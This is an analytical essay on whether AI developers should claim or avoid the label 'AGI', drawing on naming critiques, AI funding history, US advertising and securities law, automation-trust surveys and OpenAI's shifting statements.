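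Mitchell argues that the public doesn't know such names are only shorthand, even if IBM's scientists knew that their Watson program didn't read as people do. She adds that shorthand can shape what experts believe about their own systems. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that discusses her argument, says that thinking in analogies is natural and that the mistake is crediting a machine with more than the analogy supports. McDermott's rule allows for such names, because it treats a wishful name as guilty only "until proven innocent". A researcher could therefore justify calling his loop UNDERSTAND, but nobody has agreed on what would justify a claim of AGI.

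*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) gives another reason why calling a system AGI goes beyond the evidence. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy", for example, describes the state of a body and also implies that the state is good. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having, and no test score can show that the decision is right. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by performance at paid work. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks, although these are no harder to test than mental ones.

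That doesn't make every AGI claim improper. Certifying a person as healthy is acceptable when the certificate's purpose is clear. The argument is much stronger against calling a system "AGI" without a definition than against calling it "AGI by the Charter's definition".

### Whether AGI is a useful goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to give up the word as an aim as well. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

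- Illusion of consensus: people share a term and wrongly think they share a goal.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to experiments that nobody can refute.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a political or ethical choice as a purely technical one.
- Goal lottery: a goal wins through incentives, circumstances or luck, as when researchers chase the top score on a popular benchmark.
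- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized exclusion: the people and disciplines that a system will affect have no say in its goals.

The illusion of consensus is the trap most relevant to AGI claims. An investor, a psychologist and a labour minister might all hear that AGI is two years away and believe it, but each have a different system in mind. The investor may be thinking of software that can do most paid work, the psychologist of a machine that learns as fast as a child, and the minister of a mind far beyond any human's. These predictions need different evidence and call for different preparations, but because the term is familiar, none of the three asks which one the speaker meant.

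Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that people often don't realize they disagree about what "AGI" means. Researchers also disagree about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, but they know that they disagree, so they can argue about the values behind each definition. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Agüera y Arcas as saying that many people now use "AGI" for superintelligence, or for the question of whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. It isn't hard for people who follow the subject to see that definitions differ, though. Within days of Huang's announcement, Marcus and others were asking for his definition.

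People who find the goal useful reply that a field needs a shared ambition. According to Musser, researchers who thought in the 1990s that AI had become too modest in its aims rallied around AGI. Others accept most of the criticism but think better definitions would answer it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call DeepMind's levels a serious attempt at such a definition and concede that they can't rule out success. They still reject the goal, because they advise the field to pursue many specific goals instead of one, and because they think people now attach so many hopes and fears to the word that no definition can control its meaning.

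OpenAI's history supports the second point. When Brockman said "we're there", he didn't use the Charter's definition, which had been public for eight years. The paper's own suggestion for an overall goal, if the field must have one, is weaker. Nearly everyone can endorse "the support and benefit of human beings" while disagreeing about what benefits people, so this goal also invites an illusion of consensus. A possible reply is that there are established ways to check whether a product meets its users' needs.

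The paper is about what researchers should aim for, not what they may say about a finished system. A team could follow all of its advice, pursue only specific goals, and still end up with something that met a reasonable definition of AGI.

### Early promises and funding cuts

Projects also avoid the word to protect their reputation. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", which is more than the Charter requires of an AGI. Mitchell lists similar forecasts by Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky, and a 1958 newspaper report of an electronic "embryo" that the US Navy expected to walk, talk and be conscious. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) recounts how the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic, saw signs of stagnation in translation, game playing, pattern recognition and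 problem solving while the field was still optimistic.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a very negative report on AI for the British government, and a study for the US Department of Defense was just as negative. Mitchell writes that funding fell sharply in both countries. A second cycle followed in the 1980s, with "expert systems" (programs built from specialists' rules) and large government projects in Japan and the United States. It ended in another collapse late in the decade.

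Historians give overclaiming only part of the blame for the funding cuts. Some participants did blame it, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that researchers had promised their military funders too much and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal. But in 1969 the US Congress had restricted military research money to projects with a direct military use, which would have hurt long-term AI research however modest its claims. The historian Jon Agar argued in 2020 that Lighthill was applying his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also argued that the council that commissioned Lighthill had steered him in advance. Thomas Haigh, another historian, denied in 2023 that the 1970s were an "AI winter", since the research community kept growing. Broken promises probably made the field's funding easier to cut, but it is hard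 to show that more modest promises would have protected it.

The evidence of harm to careers is more direct, though it consists of personal recollections. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the term "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. Ben Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was taken for "a nutcase".

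These stories also show the harm in too much caution. If talk of thinking machines could end a career, some people with good ideas about them presumably worked on something else. A single project's restraint doesn't protect the field, because funders who feel cheated by one company may cut off the careful ones too. And the penalty for exaggeration can be short-lived. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, attributes the retreat from the term "AGI" largely to GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a breakthrough. Thirteen months after GPT-5 launched, Brockman was welcoming reporters to the AGI era.

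### Advertising and securities law

Companies that sell AI systems also have a legal reason to be careful. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before they make it, so a company can break the rule even if its claim later turns out to be true. Under its 1984 policy statement, the FTC decides what is reasonable by considering the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would want. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have such tests.

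A company would find it hard to support the claim "Our assistant is an AGI" under this rule, because experts don't agree on what evidence would be enough. But the rule doesn't cover puffery, which is praise so vague that no sensible buyer relies on it. "The world's most intelligent and aligned model" might qualify. A company can more easily argue that "AGI" is puffery too if it leaves the term vague, while publishing an exact definition gives the regulator something to test. The law therefore gives companies some reason to be vague, even though vagueness is a fault on scientific grounds.

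The FTC case closest to an AGI claim involved DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such comparisons without evidence.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts against companies that mislead investors about facts a reasonable investor would consider important. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges of making false statements about their use of AI. A year later the SEC sued Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app called Nate. According to the SEC, he told investors that AI completed the purchases, when contract workers made them by hand.

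None of these cases concerned AGI, and neither agency seems to have brought one that did. (In his first lawsuit, Musk asked a court to declare GPT-4 an AGI, but he sued as a private party and withdrew the case.) In the cases above, the regulator could compare a statement with a plain fact, such as who completed the purchases. To prosecute a false claim of AGI, it would first have to establish what the company had led people to believe.

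A speaker can also reduce the risk by presenting the claim as an opinion. In a 2015 case about share offerings, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Brockman's phrase "for me personally" was therefore prudent, whether or not he had the law in mind.

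American law therefore gives companies a good reason to adopt a claims policy like AGILAB's, which ties each statement to its support, but only a weak reason to ban a word outright. A hobbyist who publishes free code and sells nothing has even less reason.

### Trust, rivals and obligations

A grand name may lead users to trust a system too much, and the best evidence for this comes from cars. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, asked about 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving them only the systems' names. All five systems required the driver to keep watching the road. Yet 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. Some had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so the name may not explain the whole difference. What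 people say in a survey may also differ from what they do in a car.

Nobody seems to have run the corresponding experiment with "AGI". Researchers could easily do so by giving two groups the same assistant, describing it to one group as an AGI and to the other as a language model, planting errors in its answers, and counting how many each group caught. Until someone does this, the size of the effect is a guess. Denying that a system is an AGI also carries a risk, because people who hear the denial may take too few precautions with the system.

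The argument about rivals is that a declaration shows them AGI is within reach and helps them raise money to pursue it. This is somewhat persuasive for a system that nobody outside the company has seen. It is much weaker for a product like Astra, because competitors can use it and read its test scores. They would learn more from details of the method than from a declaration, and a company can keep those details secret whether or not it calls the result AGI.

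One practical reason not to claim AGI is that the claim could change a company's legal obligations. A declaration could once have changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and a company might also fear that it would bring new regulation. A company that stays silent for this reason may believe that its system is an AGI, but to outsiders its silence looks the same as scientific caution.

### Caution or strategic silence

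Altman faced that charge in August 2025. Asked on CNBC whether GPT-5 brought the world closer to AGI, he called AGI "not a super useful term" and said that companies define it differently, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman that OpenAI was trying to avoid regulation without slowing its work on stronger systems. He compared Altman to a cocaine dealer who says it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug, and thought it "smarter" for such companies to discuss AGI only in private with investors.

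Some of Altman's statements suggest sincere doubt. In January 2025 he tried to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). At a business conference that summer, he said that even the same person often defines the term in different ways (AI Magazine, 2025). AI Magazine also quotes his view that the year in which someone declares victory matters far less than the steady rate of progress. He also admitted that GPT-5 couldn't learn continuously (Sun, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*), a specific limitation that a salesman would have had no reason to mention.

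A January 2025 post by Altman doesn't fit so well with the view that "AGI" is too vague to be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence*, The Enlightened Spectator's newsletter history of OpenAI's definitions, quotes the post, in which he was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He didn't say which understanding he meant. He also wrote that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence, which he described as dramatically more capable than AGI. If "AGI" is too vague to be useful, so is a term described by comparison with it.

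Tegmark's explanation also has a gap. Dropping the word "AGI" wouldn't let OpenAI escape the EU's AI Act, which applies to "general-purpose" models, or California's September 2025 law on advanced AI, which applies to "frontier" models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. OpenAI could only hope that politicians would feel less urgency about passing more laws. Tegmark has a stake too, since his institute wants such laws.

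A cautious scientist and an evasive executive are both likely to call the term "artificial general intelligence" vague, so the remark doesn't show which one is speaking. The questions in the table distinguish them better.

| Question | Scientific caution | Strategic silence | OpenAI's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What replaces the word? | Specific results and limits | Nothing, or another vague word | Test scores and danger ratings, but also "superintelligence" |
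| What do investors hear? | The same as the public | More about AGI | Mostly private |
| When does the word come back? | When the evidence improves | When it costs less to use | With Astra, four months after the Microsoft clause lapsed |
| What happens to promises about AGI? | The company restates them in terms that others can check | They stay, and nobody can say when they apply | They are still in the Charter |

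The first row partly favors OpenAI. In the month of the CNBC interview, the company treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, which required it to add safeguards. A company trying to hide what its models could do would be unlikely to do that. But OpenAI never released its researchers' paper on levels of capability, which could have provided a more precise replacement for "AGI". The third row is ambiguous because Astra was also a much stronger model than its predecessors.

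The last row is the most damaging because, if AGI isn't a useful term, nobody can tell when OpenAI must keep its promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI first. OpenAI could have rewritten the promise in terms of measurable abilities, as it did for dangerous ones. All this shows that OpenAI questioned the term while keeping a promise that depends on it, but it doesn't prove that Altman wanted to avoid regulation.

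The Enlightened Spectator gives two readings of OpenAI's changing definitions of AGI, one suspicious and one charitable, and doesn't choose between them. In support of the suspicious reading, it argues that a company with only honest doubts would want to resolve them quickly. That isn't convincing, since researchers with nothing to sell have been trying to agree on a definition for more than twenty years.

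### When a ban blocks a true claim

A rule against saying "AGI" stops true claims as well as false ones, and it makes silence uninformative. Suppose that developers who have built an AGI would say so 60% of the time, and that developers who haven't would say so 5% of the time. If a developer says nothing, the odds that it has an AGI are multiplied by 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42, so its silence is mild evidence that it doesn't have one. If every developer bans the word, all of them are silent whatever they have built, the multiplier is 1, and outsiders learn nothing from the silence.

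How much a ban on the word "AGI" matters depends on what the developer publishes instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some companies are openly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous". Knowing that such a system can break into well-defended computers helps people prepare for it more than knowing that it is an AGI. Leaving out the word does little harm if the developer reports such abilities promptly, but a developer that bans the word and publishes little else also withholds the information people need to prepare.

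A project can also limit the harm its ban does by stating in advance what would lift it. The maker of the office agent Clerk, for example, could promise to reconsider if outside testers found that Clerk met a named definition on tasks the company hadn't seen. McDermott's remedy had a similar condition, since a researcher who used the name G0034 could change it back to UNDERSTAND once he had convinced other people. The company could also apply the ban only to its own advertising and documents, leaving employees free to say what they think and outsiders free to test the agent.
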